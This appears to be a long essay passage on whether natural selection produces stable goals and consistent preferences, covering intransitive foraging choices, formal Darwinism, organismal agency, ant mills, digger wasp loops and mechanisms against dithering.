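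People with more late noise relied more heavily on selective integration, as one would expect if it protects against this noise. A University of Oxford news item describes simulations in which selective integration led to more intransitive choices but also to more money when decisions were noisy. The result shows that a decision-maker with this kind of noise can earn more by being inconsistent, and that people seem to decide in roughly this way. A brain without late noise could do better still by adding up all the evidence. The result doesn't show that selective integration increases the number of offspring people have.

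### Does the cycle disappear under a better description?

Some people deny that the foragers are inconsistent. In Nature News' *Why 'irrational' choices can be rational* (2014), the economist Herbert Gintis said McNamara and colleagues' results were neither anomalous nor surprising. He said the choices only seem to violate transitivity because there are really more than three options, and that the modeller has usually left out the chances of options appearing and disappearing. A forum post, *The non-Independence of superficially-Irrelevant Alternatives*, similarly argues that someone who prefers A to B when they expect more B later need not prefer A to B in all circumstances.

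This reply works well for the two-day example. "Start at A, with B to fall back on" gives a 52% chance of survival, and "start at A, with C to fall back on" gives 81%, so an animal that treated them alike would be making a mistake. If we describe all the options this way, the chance of survival serves as a utility function, and the animal always picks the available option where that chance is higher.

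The same move can make any pattern of choices consistent, as it can with the hiker's destinations. We would then learn nothing about an animal from finding that its choices were transitive.

Redescription is informative only if the added detail changes what the animal can expect to get, and if we could vary that detail separately from the menu. For example, a forager might see only A and C while a light reliably signals that B is about to return and stay. If the forager prefers A because it loses little by spending time on A while B is absent, it should switch to C when the light comes on. An animal that simply prefers A whenever C is the alternative would ignore the light. Tanya Latty, a behavioural ecologist who commented on the paper in Nature News, proposed a related experiment in which animals would learn to forage for items with different probabilities of disappearing and reappearing.

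Houston, McNamara and Steer (2007), in *Do we expect natural selection to produce rational behaviour?*, noted that an animal may seem to make errors because the observer's model of the best behaviour is too simple. This is often true, and *State-Dependent Decisions Cause Apparent Violations of Rationality in Animal Choice*, a study of starlings, makes the related point that an option's value depends on the chooser's state. But if observers may keep adding to the model until it explains every apparent error, they can never discover that an animal has made a real error.

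Selective integration is harder to explain away by redescribing the options. X, Y and Z are worth the same, so a person who picks X over Y gains nothing by it. We could redescribe X as "the option that was ahead in two samples out of three", but being ahead more often doesn't make it worth more. The individual choices really are inconsistent, even though the method behind them works well on average.

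So the Bristol foragers have a consistent aim but no consistent ranking of A, B and C. An observer who knew only which food the animal took from each pair could not summarise its choices with a utility function over foods. If the observer also knew how long each food would last, they could predict the choices perfectly from one goal, a high rate of energy gain. *Factors Modulating the Occurrence of the Selective-Value Effect in Tufted Capuchin Monkeys* says that natural selection "does not operate under principles of coherence". This is right if coherence means a fixed ranking of foods, but every Bristol strategy is coherent in the sense that it maximises a single quantity.

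### Veit's case for several kinds of rationality

Veit treats transitivity as an idealisation, useful in some models and misleading in others, and thinks it is a mistake to ask whether rationality as such requires it. He starts from a distinction by the behavioural ecologist Alex Kacelnik, who says that philosophers and psychologists usually care about whether someone reasons well, economists about whether choices are consistent, and biologists about whether behaviour maximises fitness. The winter forager is rational in the biologist's sense but, if we look only at its separate choices, irrational in the economist's. Veit sees no need to decide which verdict is the true one.

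He also reviews the defences of transitivity that the economist Paul Anand criticised in 1993. One came from the philosopher Donald Davidson, who compared "preferred to" with "longer than". If length weren't transitive, it would be hard to see what measuring it with numbers meant. Anand answered with a comparison to sport, where the top team may usually beat the second team and still lose to a lower-ranked team whose players happen to suit the match. Anand claimed only that nobody had shown preferences must be like lengths, not that they are like sports results.

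The foraging models give some support to Anand's comparison. In them, A's value depends on whether it is paired with B or with C, much as a team's prospects depend on its opponent. Lengths are different, because a plank is the same length whichever plank it is beside. But if we describe the options by their consequences, we are comparing chances of survival, which behave like lengths. Whether the options are more like teams or lengths therefore depends on what we take the options to be.

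Veit also suggests, following Okasha, that we judge the strategy instead of the single choice. He imagines Bob, who queues for food three times at a conference and is offered the same salad, peaches and steak each time. Bob takes the steak, then the salad, then the peaches. His switching makes sense because he has already eaten the steak. The example is weaker than the foraging models, because Bob's appetite changes between choices and so his preferences are never cyclic at any one time. In the two-day example, the animal is equally hungry in all three comparisons.

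Pluralism settles what to call these animals, but whether or not we call them rational, maximising fitness doesn't guarantee that they rank their options in a fixed order. This biological result is the one that matters to anyone arguing that selection produces stable goals.

### Whether these choosers would go round in circles

Like the hiker, these choosers would go in circles only if someone kept making the right offers, which is hard to do with the two-day forager. Suppose someone opens and closes the sites before the animal sets out, so that it sees A and B, then B and C, then C and A. It would switch each time only if it believed each time that the two open sites were the ones it would have for both days. If it realised that all three would be available, it would choose A and stop. The energy-maximising forager would likewise settle on C if it knew that all three foods were present.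 In both cases the cycle comes from comparing choices across three situations, although the animal is only ever in one of them.

But a real animal might follow a fixed rule and never notice the trick. Suppose an experimenter keeps offering the energy-maximising forager A and C, then A and B, then B and C, with each pair arriving as soon as the last meal ends. If the forager follows the rule that suited its old environment, it eats A, B and C in turn and gains 46 units of energy in 35 units of time, or about 1.31 per unit. By eating C, B and C, it could have gained 44 units in 25, or 1.76. Its rule therefore gains energy about a quarter more slowly than it could have, which makes it a poor strategy for the new environment. But the forager isn't in an unproductive loop, because it gets a meal at every step and doesn't return to where it started with less than it had.

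The people in the experiments by Tsetsos and colleagues are easier to exploit. If a trader charged a small fee for each swap and showed X, Y and Z in the same pattern every time, someone who relied on selective integration might cycle through the options repeatedly, paying for every swap. But if they accepted each swap 60% of the time, they would accept three in a row only about 22% of the time, so the trader would often have to repeat an offer. They could also stop the losses if they noticed that they had held the same option before. Without such a trader, they lose nothing by choosing inconsistently among X, Y and Z, because the three are equally good.

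Some animals should go back and forth even though their preferences are consistent. Houston and McNamara (1981), in *How to maximize reward rate on two variable-interval paradigms*, worked out the best behaviour for an animal with two food sources that pay out at irregular intervals, one more slowly on average than the other, when switching between them takes time. For nearly all the values they considered, an animal that switches to the slower source should immediately switch back to the faster one. This is a functional oscillation because it brings in more food than any other pattern would, though an observer who saw only the repeated switching might take it for a loop.

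## Whether evolved creatures have stable goals at all

The foragers in the Bristol models maximise survival or energy gain only because the modellers gave them that goal. A real animal might make the same choices without having that goal, or any goal.

### The case for treating animals as maximisers

Behavioural ecologists, who study how behaviour helps animals survive and breed, routinely make this kind of assumption. Birch, in *Natural selection and the maximization of fitness*, quotes textbooks that tell students to expect animals to maximise their fitness. The claim is that animals behave as if they were trying to maximise fitness, not that they know what it is.

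Honeybee workers, for example, sometimes lay eggs, and other workers eat them. *Goal Attributions in Biology* (Okasha, 2022) gives the usual explanation that the workers "want" the queen's offspring to be reared instead. This reasoning uses inclusive fitness, which counts an animal's own reproduction and its effects on its relatives' reproduction, weighted by how closely they are related.

Workers' eggs are unfertilised and develop into males. A gene in one worker has a 25% chance of also being in a given son of the queen through shared descent. For a son of another worker, the average chance is 1/8 + 1/(4*k*), where *k* is the number of males the queen mated with, if each fathered an equal share of the workers. With one mate this is 37.5%, so workers should favour each other's sons over the queen's. Honeybee queens mate with many males, and with ten mates the chance falls to 15%, so workers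 should favour the queen's sons.

*The agent concept is a scientific tool* (Gardner 2019) argues that predictions like these justify talk of agents. Biologists who say that a trait has an optimum must say what it is optimal for, so they need an agent with a goal. They don't have to believe that the trait has reached its optimum. Gardner compares this to models of rabbit populations that allow fractions of a rabbit. The comparison is a fair defence of the method, but it also means that a good prediction about egg-eating is no evidence that a bee has goals, just as a good forecast of rabbit numbers is no evidence that half rabbits exist.

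### Grafen's link between selection and maximising

A proof that selection produces maximisers would be better support. The Oxford biologist Alan Grafen has tried to supply one in a series of papers that he calls the Formal Darwinism Project. Grafen (2008), in *The simplest formal argument for fitness optimization*, starts from the Price equation, which describes how the frequency of a gene changes over one generation:

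*W* × Δ*P* = Cov(*w*, *p*) + E(*w* × Δ*p*).

Here *w* is roughly the number of offspring an individual leaves, *p* is the frequency of the gene within that individual, and *W* and *P* are the population averages. The covariance is positive if individuals with more of the gene leave more offspring. The last term covers differences between parents and their own offspring, and it averages zero if inheritance is fair.

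Suppose two of four asexual animals carry a gene and leave three offspring each, while the other two leave one each. The average number of offspring is 2, and the covariance between carrying the gene and number of offspring is 0.5, so the gene's frequency rises by 0.5/2 = 0.25, from 50% to 75%.

Nothing in this equation refers to a goal. Grafen therefore adds an optimisation programme, which is the problem of finding which of an animal's possible bodies and behaviours would give it the highest fitness. He then links this to the equation by proving that if every individual already has the best possible design, no gene is expected to change in frequency and no feasible alternative would spread. Conversely, if no gene, real or imaginary, is expected to change in frequency and no feasible alternative would spread, every individual has the best possible design.

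Birch argues that these links don't show that populations settle where everyone is maximising fitness. In the standard counterexample, people with one copy of the sickle-cell variant are protected against malaria, but people with two copies have sickle-cell disease. Suppose the relative fitness of people with no copies, one copy and two copies is 0.8, 1 and 0. The population then settles when the variant makes up one sixth of all copies of the gene, and only about 28% of newborns have the best combination, which is one copy. If everyone started with that combination, half their children would not have it.

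Both cases are consistent with Grafen's proofs. In the first, his conditions for an optimum aren't met, because an imaginary gene that protected against malaria without causing disease would spread. In the second, the conditions are met, but only until the population breeds. Birch acknowledges that Grafen himself has drawn attention to such cases. A later paper, *Inclusive fitness is an indispensable approximation for understanding organismal design* (Levin and Grafen, 2019), accepts the technical difficulties but argues that social biology would be more or less impossible without the idea of inclusive fitness.

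Okasha reached a similar verdict in *Agents and Goals in Evolution* (2018). Wilson, in a review of the book, quotes Okasha's conclusion that the assumption of adaptation needs support on "empirical rather than theoretical grounds". So biologists have to find out case by case whether an animal behaves like a maximiser.

### Unity of purpose

Okasha's condition for treating an organism as an agent is what he calls unity of purpose. The organism's traits must have evolved because they contributed to one overall goal, its fitness. If some traits evolved for other reasons and work against that goal, describing the organism as an agent will mislead biologists about those traits.

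His main example is the fruit fly *Drosophila pseudoobscura*. Some males carry a version of the X chromosome with genes that prevent them from making sperm with a Y chromosome. These males produce far fewer sperm than others, but all of their working sperm carry the X. The trait spread because it benefits the genes on that chromosome. It doesn't benefit the male, and it reduces his chances of reproducing, even though his courtship increases them.

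Organisms have mechanisms that limit such conflicts, including the usually fair division of chromosomes among sperm and eggs. Okasha thinks they work well enough that we can usually treat organisms as agents. David Haig is less optimistic in *Genetic dissent and individual compromise* (2014). Relatives share only some of their genes, so what an animal does for a relative often benefits some of the animal's genes and not others. Suppose an animal's mother will have her next litter with a different male. Helping her can benefit the genes the animal inherited from her, since the new litter may carry copies of them, but not the genes it inherited from its father. Haig suggests seeing the individual as an arbiter between these interests.

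Wilson objects that unity comes in degrees. If a single gene that benefits at the organism's expense were enough to destroy unity, hardly any organism would count as an agent. But if agents can have some disunity, as people do, Okasha's condition doesn't set a limit on how much. This is a good objection, but it is more a reason to measure how far an organism meets the condition than to abandon it.

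But even perfect unity wouldn't give an animal goals of its own. Okasha's condition concerns what traits evolved for, and he says that a honeybee eating an egg doesn't really want anything and is "simply obeying its hormonal impulses". He also draws no conclusion about psychological unity from harmony among genes. Selection could therefore produce an organism whose traits all serve one purpose but that has no values to reflect on.

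### Routines that evolved because they worked

Evolutionary psychologists sometimes say that organisms are adaptation-executers, not fitness-maximisers. On this view, animals carry out routines that helped their ancestors reproduce, and they need not aim to reproduce.

Okasha, following Louise Barrett's book *Beyond the Brain*, says that experiments found no planning in the hunting spider *Portia*, even though it appears to scan the terrain before setting out and often has to lose sight of its prey to get around an obstacle. At each moment the spider chooses a direction by a simple rule about horizontal lines in its field of view, and this rule leads it to the prey by the most direct route. An observer who thought the spider was planning would predict its usual detours correctly, but might go wrong if someone rearranged the lines.

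Some freshwater plankton move up and down each day in response to light. Okasha thinks the benefit is probably something correlated with light, such as avoiding predators. If so, plankton in a tank without predators should still respond to a lamp, because light triggers the movement.

The same reasoning applies to animals that do seem to want things. In the forum essay *Contra "Strong Coherence"*, DragonGod (2023) points out that fear, play, friendship and love probably evolved because they promoted survival, exploration, cooperation and reproduction. Yet humans and other mammals seem to value them for themselves. For example, people don't usually end a friendship when it stops helping them reproduce.

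This is strong evidence against the idea that animals pursue fitness, but not against the idea that they have stable goals. A dog that wants food, play and company for their own sake throughout its life could be a very good approximate agent.

### Whether evolved preferences track fitness

Korb and Brumley (2015), in *The Evolution of Utility, Or Why Is Sex Fun?*, used a simulation to test how such likings relate to fitness. They were responding to the economists Larry Samuelson and Jeroen Swinkels, who had argued that animals have likings because they are bad at predicting what will help them reproduce. If an animal underestimates the benefit of an action, a liking for that action can make up the difference. Korb and Brumley accepted this, but not the further conclusion that likings should be uncorrelated with fitness.

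Their simulated creatures lived on a grid of 41 by 41 squares and could take either of two actions, here called A and B. Each creature had a predicted chance of success for A, *p*′, a predicted chance for B, *q*′, and an inherited liking for A, *y*. It chose A whenever

*p*′ − *q*′ + *y* > 0.

A successful action produced one offspring on a neighbouring square if that square was empty. The offspring inherited its parent's numbers, with random mutations in those that Korb and Brumley allowed to evolve. Each setting had 30 runs, each starting with 40 creatures and lasting 501 steps.

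In the first experiment the likings evolved while the predictions stayed fixed:

| True chance of success (A, B) | Predicted chance (A, B) | Mean correlation between liking for A and offspring |
|---|---|---|
| 15%, 20% | 16%, 20% | −0.0125 |
| 20%, 20% | 20%, 20% | −0.0002 |
| 20%, 15% | 19%, 14% | 0.0120 |

Korb and Brumley concluded that the correlation is negative when creatures overestimate A and positive when they underestimate it. But A was also the worse action in the first setting and the better one in the third. A creature that likes A more is more likely to choose it, so whether A was the better action could by itself explain the signs. The correlations are also tiny, since a correlation of 0.012 accounts for only about 0.014% of the variation in offspring.

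Selection could have acted on the likings even though the correlations were small. The correlations were largest early in the runs and shrank as the population became more genetically uniform. Once nearly every creature likes A enough to choose it, any remaining differences in liking don't affect the number of offspring.

In the second experiment both likings and predictions could evolve, starting at different times. When the creatures initially underestimated A, the average liking for it depended on which began to evolve first:

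| Likings evolve from | Predictions evolve from | Average liking for A |
|---|---|---|
| the start | step 150 | 0.84 |
| the start | the start | 0.63 |
| step 150 | the start | 0.40 |

Korb and Brumley think that feelings evolved before prediction in real animals too, and so became attached to beneficial actions. The experiment supports the claim about timing, but average liking also reached 0.74 when predictions never evolved and were accurate from the start, which left no errors for liking to correct.

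The likely reason is that a choice depends only on whether the total of A's predicted advantage and the creature's liking for A is above zero. Suppose two creatures predict equal success for A and B, but their likings for A are 0.3 and 0.9. Both choose A, so selection favours neither. If they enter a new environment where A seems 50 percentage points less likely to succeed than B, the first switches to B and the second still chooses A. Selection can therefore make preferences reliable for the choices that ancestors faced while leaving them arbitrary for other choices.

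Selection can even favour creatures that don't want to maximise their fitness over creatures that do. Alger (2023), in *Evolutionarily stable preferences*, imagines pairs of individuals fishing in a shared lake. If one puts in effort *x* and the other puts in *y*, the first has fitness

(10 − *y*/2) × *x* − *x*².

Two fitness-maximisers each choose an effort of 4 and have a fitness of 16. A spiteful newcomer that cares about its own fitness minus half of the other's chooses an effort of about 4.52. A maximiser that knows this reduces its effort to 3.87, because fishing has become less rewarding. The newcomer's fitness is then about 16.02 and the maximiser's about 14.98. While spiteful individuals are rare, they nearly always meet maximisers, so they spread.

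This works only if the maximiser can tell what the newcomer wants. If it couldn't, it would still choose 4, and the newcomer could earn at most 16, whatever effort it made. But when preferences are visible, having a stable goal other than fitness can make a creature fitter than pursuing fitness would.

### Several values without a single utility function

DragonGod's essay mainly argues against the assumption in AI safety that capable systems maximise a single fixed utility function, which it calls strong coherence. DragonGod described the argument as low-confidence speculation, but its claim that a creature can avoid dominated strategies without having one fixed utility function applies directly to animals. A strategy is dominated if some alternative does better whatever others do.

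Suppose a dog can spend an hour in the barn, on the porch or in the shed. Whatever other animals do, the barn provides 3 units of food and 1 of company, the porch provides 1 of food and 3 of company, and the shed provides neither. In the morning the dog gives food twice as much weight as company, so the barn scores 7 and the porch 5. In the evening it gives company twice as much weight as food, so the porch scores 7 and the barn 5. The dog never chooses the shed, which is dominated, but no fixed pair of weights explains why it chooses the barn in the morning and the porch in the evening.

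DragonGod quotes another forum member, TurnTrout, who describes utility as a measuring stick. Someone who cares about both dogs and diamonds can use it to avoid wasting resources that could have brought more of either. They don't need to apply the same utility function in every situation to do this.

A defender of utility functions could add the time of day to the description of the dog's options, as with the lizard's body temperature. One function would then cover both choices, but it would be useful only if an observer could learn how the weights change and use that to predict next week's choices.

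Part of the disagreement is about the word "goal", which makes no difference to how the dog behaves. One commenter on the essay thought that goal-directed behaviour could itself consist of many context-dependent influences that gradually learn not to obstruct one another. DragonGod welcomed the comment but wasn't sure that "goal-directed" was the right name for this.

### The dispute over biological agency

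Some biologists go further than Okasha's metaphor and say that all organisms, including bacteria and plants, really are agents. In *Biological agency* (*Journal of Evolutionary Biology*, 2024), DiFrisco and Gawne criticise one version of this concept as empty. In that version, organisms have a capacity for goal-directed, self-determining activity that neither natural selection nor underlying mechanisms can explain.

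The sceptics' best argument is that behaviour alone doesn't reveal a goal. Some people who think animals have goals define a goal as a state that a system reliably reaches from many starting points, even after disturbances. Death fits this definition, but calling it an animal's goal tells us nothing about the animal's biology. An observer also can't identify the goal by choosing whatever seems good for the animal. Male antechinuses, which are small marsupials, mate so frantically that they die shortly after the breeding season, and males that researchers keep from mating live longer. The frantic mating harms the male, but researchers have to count offspring to find out whether it is adaptive.

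DiFrisco and Gawne conclude that apparent goals are either adaptations, which selection explains, or mental representations, which perhaps very few species have. They think this leaves nothing for a general concept of agency to explain.

In *A response to 'Biological agency'*, the science writer Philip Ball accepts that some proponents have made the claims that DiFrisco and Gawne attack, but he defends a more modest view. He argues that agency is real and arises from selection and mechanisms, much as melting is real and arises from interactions between molecules. Selection explains why foxes chase hares, but it doesn't predict whether a particular fox will chase a particular hare, because the fox may be too well fed to bother or busy with its young. Ball thinks a theory of agency should explain how animals set priorities among such goals.

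Ball is right that selection doesn't explain how a fox decides, but he describes what a theory of agency should do without providing one. He also concedes that how to identify a goal an animal fails to reach is a good question. Quanta Magazine (2026) reports that calling living things goal-directed isn't controversial, but warns that talk of agency could distract from studying mechanisms. Neither side denies that the fox is trying to catch the hare, so the fox could have stable goals whichever side is right.

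### A test for approximate agents

A better test is to see how well goals predict behaviour. *Genetic conflicts and the case for licensed anthropomorphizing* quotes a recipe from the philosopher Daniel Dennett: treat the thing as a rational agent, work out what it ought to believe and want, and predict that it will act accordingly. An observer should write down a set of goals in advance, then record the range of situations in which they predict the animal's behaviour, how long they keep doing so, and how often they are wrong. The observer should also compare these predictions with those of a simple routine, which may be just as accurate.

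Okasha describes a good case to study, an ant infected by the liver fluke *Dicrocoelium dendriticum*. Every evening the ant climbs to the top of a blade of grass and clamps its jaws onto the tip. This makes a sheep more likely to swallow it, which the fluke needs to complete its life cycle. The ant's other behaviour, such as foraging, still serves its own survival and reproduction.

Suppose an observer predicts the ant's behaviour by assuming that it wants to find food and stay safe, and checks on it every hour for ten days. If the ant spends eight hours of each night on the grass and otherwise behaves like a healthy ant, 80 of the 240 predictions will be wrong. The average error rate of one third is misleading, because all the errors fall in the same eight hours every night. Watching for another month wouldn't improve the predictions.

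The observer could add a third goal, being at the top of a blade of grass at night. The errors would then nearly disappear, and the goals would not need to change again while the infection lasted. The ant is a good approximate agent by this test, even though the third goal is likely to kill it. It still lacks unity of purpose by Okasha's standard, because its climbing benefits the fluke.

The third goal might still be only a routine. To find out, the observer could bend a blade of grass until its tip touched the ground beside a taller, upright blade. An ant that wanted to be high up should move to the taller blade, but an ant that just walked to the end of whatever it was on would clamp its jaws onto the lowered tip. If the ant clamped onto the lowered tip, the observer could still use the goal to predict its behaviour well in an ordinary field, but not on bent grass.

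## Loops that animals fall into, and mechanisms that prevent them

Army ants can march in a circle until they die, even without a parasite. They are blind and navigate by following other ants' chemical trails. If a trail closes into a ring, each ant follows the ones ahead and the group keeps circling, which biologists call an ant mill. Futility Closet's *Round and Round* (2015) quotes the American naturalist William Beebe, who came across a mill 365 metres in circumference in the jungle of British Guiana. It was six lines of ants wide in many places, and most of the ants were carrying eggs or larvae.

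Ant mills, in which ants follow one another's trail in a circle, are among the clearest unproductive loops in nature. Whether they count against the view that selection removes such loops depends on how often they form, how much harm they do, and how much trail following helps ants the rest of the time.

### Ant mills

A mill forms when a disturbance separates a group of foragers from the main column, according to Delsuc (2003), in *Army Ants Trapped by Their Evolutionary History*. Mills seem to be uncommon. *A unique case of circular milling in ants* (Schneirla, 1944) discusses one in the open in Panama and an earlier one in a laboratory. Schacht's *YouTube: Death Spiral of Army Ants* quotes a biologist who filmed a mill at a university in Venezuela and called it "very rare". These reports give impressions rather than counts, and a small mill under fallen leaves could easily go unnoticed.

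How much harm the mill does is also uncertain. Futility Closet says the ants march until they die of exhaustion, but Schacht says only that they sometimes do. Even when they die, selection against the behaviour is weaker than the deaths suggest, because the queen is not in the mill and workers leave few or no offspring of their own. The workers' deaths matter to selection only to the extent that they reduce the colony's reproduction.

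Trail following, meanwhile, feeds the colony every day. Couzin and Franks report in *Self-organized lane formation and optimized traffic flow in army ants* that colonies of one species have up to 200,000 foragers and bring in more than 3,000 prey items an hour along columns over 100 metres long. Suppose a mill kills 5,000 of those foragers, or 2.5%, and 1 colony in 100 ever forms one. The average loss is then 0.025% of foragers. If ants that followed trails less faithfully never formed mills but caught 0.1% less prey, the smaller catch would reduce a colony's reproduction about four times as much as mills do, assuming that reproduction is proportional to both foragers and catch. Nobody has measured these losses, but the example shows how a fatal loop could persist as a by-product of a useful rule.

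Marching in columns is less obviously useful. *Directional raids by army ants as an adaption to patchily distributed food* points out that most ants in a column run over ground that others have already covered, so they contribute almost nothing to the search. It explains columns as an adaptation to food that comes in patches.

Delsuc's title suggests instead that the ants are stuck with behaviour they inherited. Genetic evidence from the same year indicated that army ants throughout the world inherited their way of life from a single ancestor in the mid-Cretaceous. But Brady, Fisher and colleagues (2014), in *The rise of army ants and their relatives*, found only weak support for army ants forming a single lineage. If several lineages took up mass raiding separately, then mass raiding, along with the mills it produces, looks less like a historical accident and more like something selection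 repeatedly favoured.

### The digger wasp story

The most famous insect loop is that of the digger wasp, though many of these wasps escape it. A female paralyses a cricket, drags it to her burrow, leaves it at the entrance and goes inside before pulling it in. The story is that if someone moves the cricket a few inches while she is inside, she will bring it back to the entrance and go in alone again, however many times this happens. Wooldridge, an engineer, told the story in a popular book on the brain in 1963, with the wasp repeating the routine forty times. Daniel Dennett and the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter then made it a standard example of behaviour that looks intelligent but is purely mechanical.

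*The Sphex story* (Keijzer, 2013) traced the anecdote to the French naturalist Henri Fabre, who published the experiment in 1879. Fabre moved one wasp's cricket forty times without any change in her behaviour. But when he repeated the experiment with another colony of the same species, a wasp seized the cricket after two or three trials and dragged it straight into her burrow. Her neighbours did the same, some sooner and some later. Fabre treated these wasps as exceptions, without saying why.

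Other naturalists repeated the test, including the American entomologists George and Elizabeth Peckham, and later the ethologists Baerends, Teschner and Brockmann. Keijzer's review gives these results:

| Observer | Wasps | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Fabre | *Sphex flavipennis*, first colony | One wasp repeated the visit 40 times without changing |
| Fabre | *Sphex flavipennis*, another colony | Wasps changed after a few trials |
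| The Peckhams | One *Sphex ichneumonea*, on three days | She changed after 4, 4 and 7 visits |
| Baerends | *Ammophila adriaansei* | Wasps changed after up to 20 visits |
| Teschner | *Ammophila sabulosa* | Wasps changed after 3 or 4 visits at most |
| Brockmann | 31 *Sphex ichneumoneus* | 12 repeated the visit all 15 times, and 10 changed sooner |

Wooldridge probably knew that the evidence was mixed. His likely source, a 1931 book by H. G. Wells, Julian Huxley and G. P. Wells, describes the Peckhams' contrary result in the same paragraph as Fabre's. Wooldridge left out the Peckhams' result. He also left out Fabre's name, which made the story hard to check. Philosophers and cognitive scientists went on citing Wooldridge for decades.

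In Brockmann's study, the largest of these, 39% of the wasps did keep to the routine through all fifteen repetitions. (Five of the others gave up looking for their prey, and four didn't finish for other reasons.) After the last repetition, Brockmann put the prey back exactly where the wasp had left it, and the wasp always drew it in. The loop lasted only as long as someone kept moving the prey, whereas an ant mill continues without any intervention.

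Prey sometimes goes missing without human interference. Brockmann listed six natural causes, and Teschner watched caterpillars slide down sandy slopes while wasps were in their burrows. One wasp failed six times to grab her caterpillar before it slid away. On the seventh attempt she gripped it by the middle, dragged it above the entrance, and braked it with her legs while she turned round. So the loop occurs in the wild, but it usually means only a few extra trips.

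The repeated visit may not be a mistake. Some wasps turn round in the burrow, so they would have to learn another way to turn before they could skip the visit. Brockmann thought that repositioning the prey and going back in was almost certainly adaptive, because badly placed prey can easily get stuck when the wasp pulls it in. The behaviour looks pointless mainly if one assumes that the visit is only an inspection. Wasps' inspections can also be impressive. Neuroscience News' *Wasp Mothers Juggle Nests with Memory That Rivals Human Scheduling* reports that digger wasps keep track of up to nine burrows and deliver food with an error rate of 1.5%.

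### Birds at windows and animals in cages

Birds that attack their reflections are easy to explain, because chasing off rivals is a useful rule and large panes of glass are recent. Pacing in caged animals is harder to explain. Bears, big cats and mink in captivity often walk the same short route for long periods. Biologists call repetitive behaviour with no obvious function a stereotypy. Wild animals seldom face the confinement that causes this pacing. It is also hard to judge how much pacing reduces the number of offspring, since keepers feed the animals and often decide which ones breed.

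Pacing could be a by-product of an urge to roam or look for food, which would take the animal somewhere new if it weren't caged. Confinement could also have damaged the animal's ability to stop what it is doing. After a move to a large and varied enclosure, the pacing should fade if it comes from the urge to roam, but continue if it comes from lasting damage. Pacing might also calm the animal, which would make it at least partly useful.

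### Feeding, drinking and dithering

Selection has had far more opportunity to act on loops that threaten animals every day. Suppose a hungry and thirsty animal needs 10 units each of food and water and takes in one unit a minute. The simplest rule is to attend to whichever need is greater. This rule works very well if food and water are in the same place. Marshall, Favreau-Peigné and colleagues (2015), in *Cross inhibition improves activity selection when switching incurs time costs*, note that it is provably the best rule when switching takes no time.

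Suppose now that the water is four minutes' walk from the food, and that the animal compares its needs every minute, staying where it is if they are equal. It eats for one minute, which leaves it more thirsty than hungry, so it walks to the water. It drinks for two minutes, is now more hungry than thirsty, and walks back. If it continues like this, it will need 60 minutes to satisfy both needs, including 40 minutes of walking. An animal that ate its fill, walked once and then drank would finish in 24 minutes.

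This is dithering, in which the effort of switching cancels the benefit. It happens because the animal's decision rule leaves out the walk, not because the animal has cyclic preferences. The animal correctly identifies its greater need at every comparison.

Eating until full isn't ideal either, because a predator might interrupt the animal before it has drunk anything. Marshall and colleagues therefore scored their model animal at the moment of interruption, by adding the square of its remaining need for food to the square of its remaining need for water. Squaring makes one large shortage worse than two moderate ones. If the interruption comes after 14 minutes, the animals in this example score as follows:

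| Rule | Food and water still needed | Penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Always attend to the greater need | 7 and 8 | 113 |
| Eat until full, then drink | 0 and 10 | 100 |
| Eat for five minutes, then drink | 5 and 5 | 50 |

A good mechanism should therefore keep the animal at one activity for a while, but not until it has satisfied that need completely.

### Positive feedback and cross-inhibition

Houston and Sumida proposed one such mechanism in 1985. In their model, the tendency to eat is the animal's need for food plus a feedback term, and eating strengthens the feedback:

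change in feedback = *β* × rate of eating − *α* × feedback.

Here *β* sets how strongly eating encourages more eating, and *α* sets how fast this effect fades. The same equation applies to drinking.

With *β* = 2 and *α* = 0.5, the feedback from steady eating rises towards 4 units. If the animal in the example starts by eating, its need for food falls by one unit a minute, but the feedback rises faster at first, so its tendency to eat increases. It leaves for the water after about 3.2 minutes. The feedback from eating fades on the way, so the animal doesn't turn back, and it drinks for about seven minutes when it arrives.

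Marshall and colleagues added cross-inhibition, in which the drive to eat suppresses the drive to drink and the other way round. Suppose that the two needs are equal but one drive is slightly ahead. If *d* is the rate at which each drive decays towards the level that its need supports, and *k* is the strength of inhibition, then

change in lead = (*k* − *d*) × lead.

When *d* is 2 and *k* is 3, one drive's lead over the other grows about 2.7-fold per unit of time, until the losing drive reaches zero or the animal's needs change. When *k* is 1, the lead shrinks just as fast, which keeps the drives close together and makes another switch likely. Strong inhibition makes an even balance between the drives unstable, so the animal commits to one activity.

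The researchers simulated the model for many strengths of feedback and inhibition, varying the travel time and the chance of interruption tenfold. The penalty was always lowest when there was cross-inhibition and inhibition was stronger than decay. Precise tuning mattered little, since all the settings in this favourable region came within 3% of the best one found, while the best and worst settings differed by an average of more than 12%.

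Marshall and colleagues conclude that selection should consistently favour such mechanisms. Their model supports this only if animals with a lower penalty have more offspring and the mechanism's benefits outweigh its drawbacks. The model is also linear, and each resource in it satisfies just one need, although many real foods provide both nutrients and water.

Behavioural experiments provide better evidence that animals avoid dithering. Marshall and colleagues cite several studies in which animals made longer visits and switched less often when food sources were farther apart, as they should if they take into account the time and energy that travel takes. These studies don't identify the mechanism, because an earlier model by Ludlow, in which the current activity inhibits all the others, produces much the same behaviour as Houston and Sumida's model.

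### When the defence goes wrong

A mechanism that prevents dithering can also make an animal persist for too long. Bose, Reina and Marshall (2019), in *Inhibition and excitation shape activity selection*, studied a more realistic circuit with random noise. When excitation was twice as strong as inhibition, the model animal changed its mind, on average, faster than it could walk between two foods. When the strengths were equal, its motivation settled into an internal rhythm that reduced this wasteful dithering. The rhythm repeatedly widened the gap between the two drives, so the animal could eat for a useful length of time, and then narrowed it, so the animal could easily switch.

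But when its initial needs were very unequal, the model animal sometimes ate only one food. In one case it didn't switch even after it had completely satisfied its need for that food. This produced a low penalty over a short period because the animal spent no time travelling, but over a longer period it would have gone without the other food altogether.

Many neuroscientists think that the basal ganglia, structures deep in the vertebrate brain, help select and sustain actions. In the theory behind *Simulated Dopamine Modulation of a Neurorobotic Model of the Basal Ganglia* (2024), these structures hold back competing actions and release the one with the strongest support. A loop through the thalamus and cortex then reinforces the action in progress. In simulations, a rival action sometimes needed 76% more support than the current action to displace it. Dopamine, a chemical messenger, adjusts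 this balance.

The same study tested the theory in a small robot that behaved somewhat like a hungry rat, first keeping to the walls of an arena and then carrying cylinders to lit corners. At intermediate levels of simulated dopamine it succeeded in all 30 trials. At very low and very high levels it always failed, sometimes because it got stuck in what the researchers call a behavioural trap. At high levels it could repeatedly approach a cylinder and fail to grasp it. At low levels it sometimes failed to raise its gripper arm. It then kept detecting the arm as an obstacle, much as a bird keeps responding to its own reflection, and circled slowly until the trial ended.

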